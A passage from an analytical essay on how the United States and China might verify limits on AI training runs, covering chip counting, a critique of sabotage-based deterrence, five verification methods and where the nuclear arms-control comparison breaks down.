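That is about three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, though well below the largest recent training runs. With servers, networking and cooling, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need 28 megawatts, enough for more than 20,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and the site needs a supplier for that much power. A government that knows the number and type of its rival's chips can work out the largest training run the rival could have done.

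It still wouldn't know what the chips were doing. The most developed version of this worry is AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM, the idea that rivals would deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. For that to work, each government must be able to tell when the other is getting close to superintelligence. The article gives four reasons why it may not be able to:

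- **Counting hardware can mislead.** Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much as chips. DeepSeek's model of January 2025, which had needed far less hardware than its American rivals, took senior American officials by surprise.
- **Progress may come in bursts.** A lab could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign intelligence had understood what it was.
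- **The work is spread out.** At least a dozen American labs build advanced models, some at several sites, and China has many labs of its own.
- **Watching looks like stealing.** A spy who can see how close a lab is to superintelligence can probably also copy its methods, so each country has good reason to keep the other's spies out.

Either a false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and order sabotage. Or they might miss a new kind of model and find out too late. Each government would also know that the other could make these mistakes, and might attack first for fear of being attacked.

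OpenAI's loss figures support the point about algorithms and bursts. The loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, but the public could not see this until the company chose to publish its data in November. Foreign spies may have known sooner. Still, the example suggests that watching a rival's buildings may not be enough to follow its progress.

The critique applies less strongly to an agreement than to MAIM. Under an agreement, a government that saw a suspicious stockpile could ask about it and send inspectors, so a false alarm would lead to brief diplomatic friction instead of the destruction of a data centre. But missed breakthroughs would be just as serious, because a lab that found a much better method could obey every limit on chips and still get ahead.

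### Five ways of checking

Scher and colleagues would check their limits on training mainly by tracking chips and verifying what people use them for. Technical proposals for verification mostly combine five methods, which are useful for different things:

| Method | What it would detect | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that disappear after leaving the factory | Practical for new chips, with large gaps for old and smuggled ones |
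| Location checks | Chips that have moved to another country or region | Simple in principle, but the two governments have not agreed to use them |
| Records of training runs | Runs above a limit, and computing time a lab cannot explain | Labs keep their own logs, but independent checks are still at the research stage |
| Inspections | Hidden uses of chips, and cheating on tests | Under way at Anthropic, with no known plan for foreign inspectors |
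| Protected whistleblowers | Secret sites, hidden methods and orders to cheat | Some legal protection in the United States, and very little in China |

**A chip registry** would list every advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and address, and owners would report when they sell or scrap a chip. Only a few companies make such chips, so each chip could be registered as it leaves the factory. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 2% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 150 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05).

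Sampling cannot find a chip that was never on the list. The owners of China's many smuggled chips are unlikely to come forward unless both governments promise not to punish them. A Chinese factory could also under-report what it makes. If a country has a million chips, missing just 2% would leave 20,000 uncounted, enough for the run in the calculation above.

**Location checks** work because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signature that only it can produce. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer.

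The cheat could, however, extract the secret key from the chip and put it in an ordinary computer near the questioner. The method is also too imprecise to detect a chip being moved from a declared data centre to a secret one across town. The larger obstacle is political. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers proposed compulsory tracking. Chinese officials might accept the checks more readily if chips in America were checked too.

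**Records of training runs** would show what a lab did with its chips. In 100 days, 20,000 chips provide 48 million chip-hours. If a lab's records account for only 43 million, inspectors can ask about the other five million, which would be enough for about 7 × 10^24 calculations. The lab would also save copies of the model at regular intervals during training so that inspectors could test whether the records are true. An inspector would pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training from the first on the same data, and check whether the result matches the second. This takes only a small fraction of the original computing power, though the match will not be exact because of small rounding differences between chips.

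A lab could disguise a forbidden training run as other work. The easiest disguise is serving customers, since a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for paying users. The checks would also expose the lab's data and methods to the inspector. Researchers hope to automate the checks inside sealed computers that report only whether the rules were kept, but both governments would have to trust whoever built the computers.

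Inspections could expose some of these disguises. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have much the same access as employees and would examine the whole training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the September accord between the White House and American AI companies recommended similar steps.

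These evaluators check American companies' promises to the American public. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe their reports, and no American lab would give a Chinese inspector the access an employee has. Each country could inspect its own labs and let the other set some of the questions, or the two could admit inspectors from a third country that both trusted. Inspectors confined to data centres would see fewer secrets but learn less about algorithms. Under any of these arrangements, inspectors could visit only declared sites.

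**Whistleblowers** might be the only way to discover a hidden site, or a powerful method that a lab had kept secret. A secret project needs hundreds of engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them might talk. California already protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks. An agreement could add rewards, a secure way to contact inspectors and a promise of asylum.

A government can prevent whistleblowing by dividing the work so that few people understand it, or by frightening the people involved. In China, an engineer who told foreigners about a secret AI project could expect to be tried as a spy. Beijing would therefore learn more from whistleblowers about American cheating than Washington would about Chinese cheating. American negotiators would probably want stronger inspections in China to make up for this, and the Chinese would probably refuse.

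The methods are stronger together because a country hiding a training run would need unregistered chips, electricity use that nobody questioned and a large staff who kept quiet. That looks difficult for a very large run and much easier for a small one, so the agreement would work only as long as small runs stayed harmless.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other, but they still limited their missiles. In the 1970s they relied on satellites to count launchers. Later treaties let inspectors visit bases, and New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Like missiles, advanced chips are physical, expensive and made in few places, which helps with checking compliance. The Soviet example also shows that inspectors can miss some things as long as they find a violation before the violator can gain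 much from it. If a forbidden training run takes 100 days, monthly checks might be enough.

The comparison with missiles becomes less helpful after that. A missile has one purpose, while the same chip can run a hospital's records or train a forbidden model. A country can also destroy an illegal missile in front of inspectors, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a trained model, because a model is a file.

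Unlike a fixed limit on missiles, which means much the same thing ten years later, a fixed limit on computing power would also weaken as methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a lab that keeps to the limit can do what once took eight times as much computing power. A run that took 100 days would take less than 13, so it could start and finish between monthly checks. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit and agree each time on how much the methods had improved, which is what they find hardest to see.

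Finally, the Soviet Union and the United States began limiting their long-range missiles when their forces were roughly equal, so a common ceiling restricted both about equally. The United States is ahead in AI and wants to stay there. To agree on a limit, it and China would have to settle what happens to that lead.
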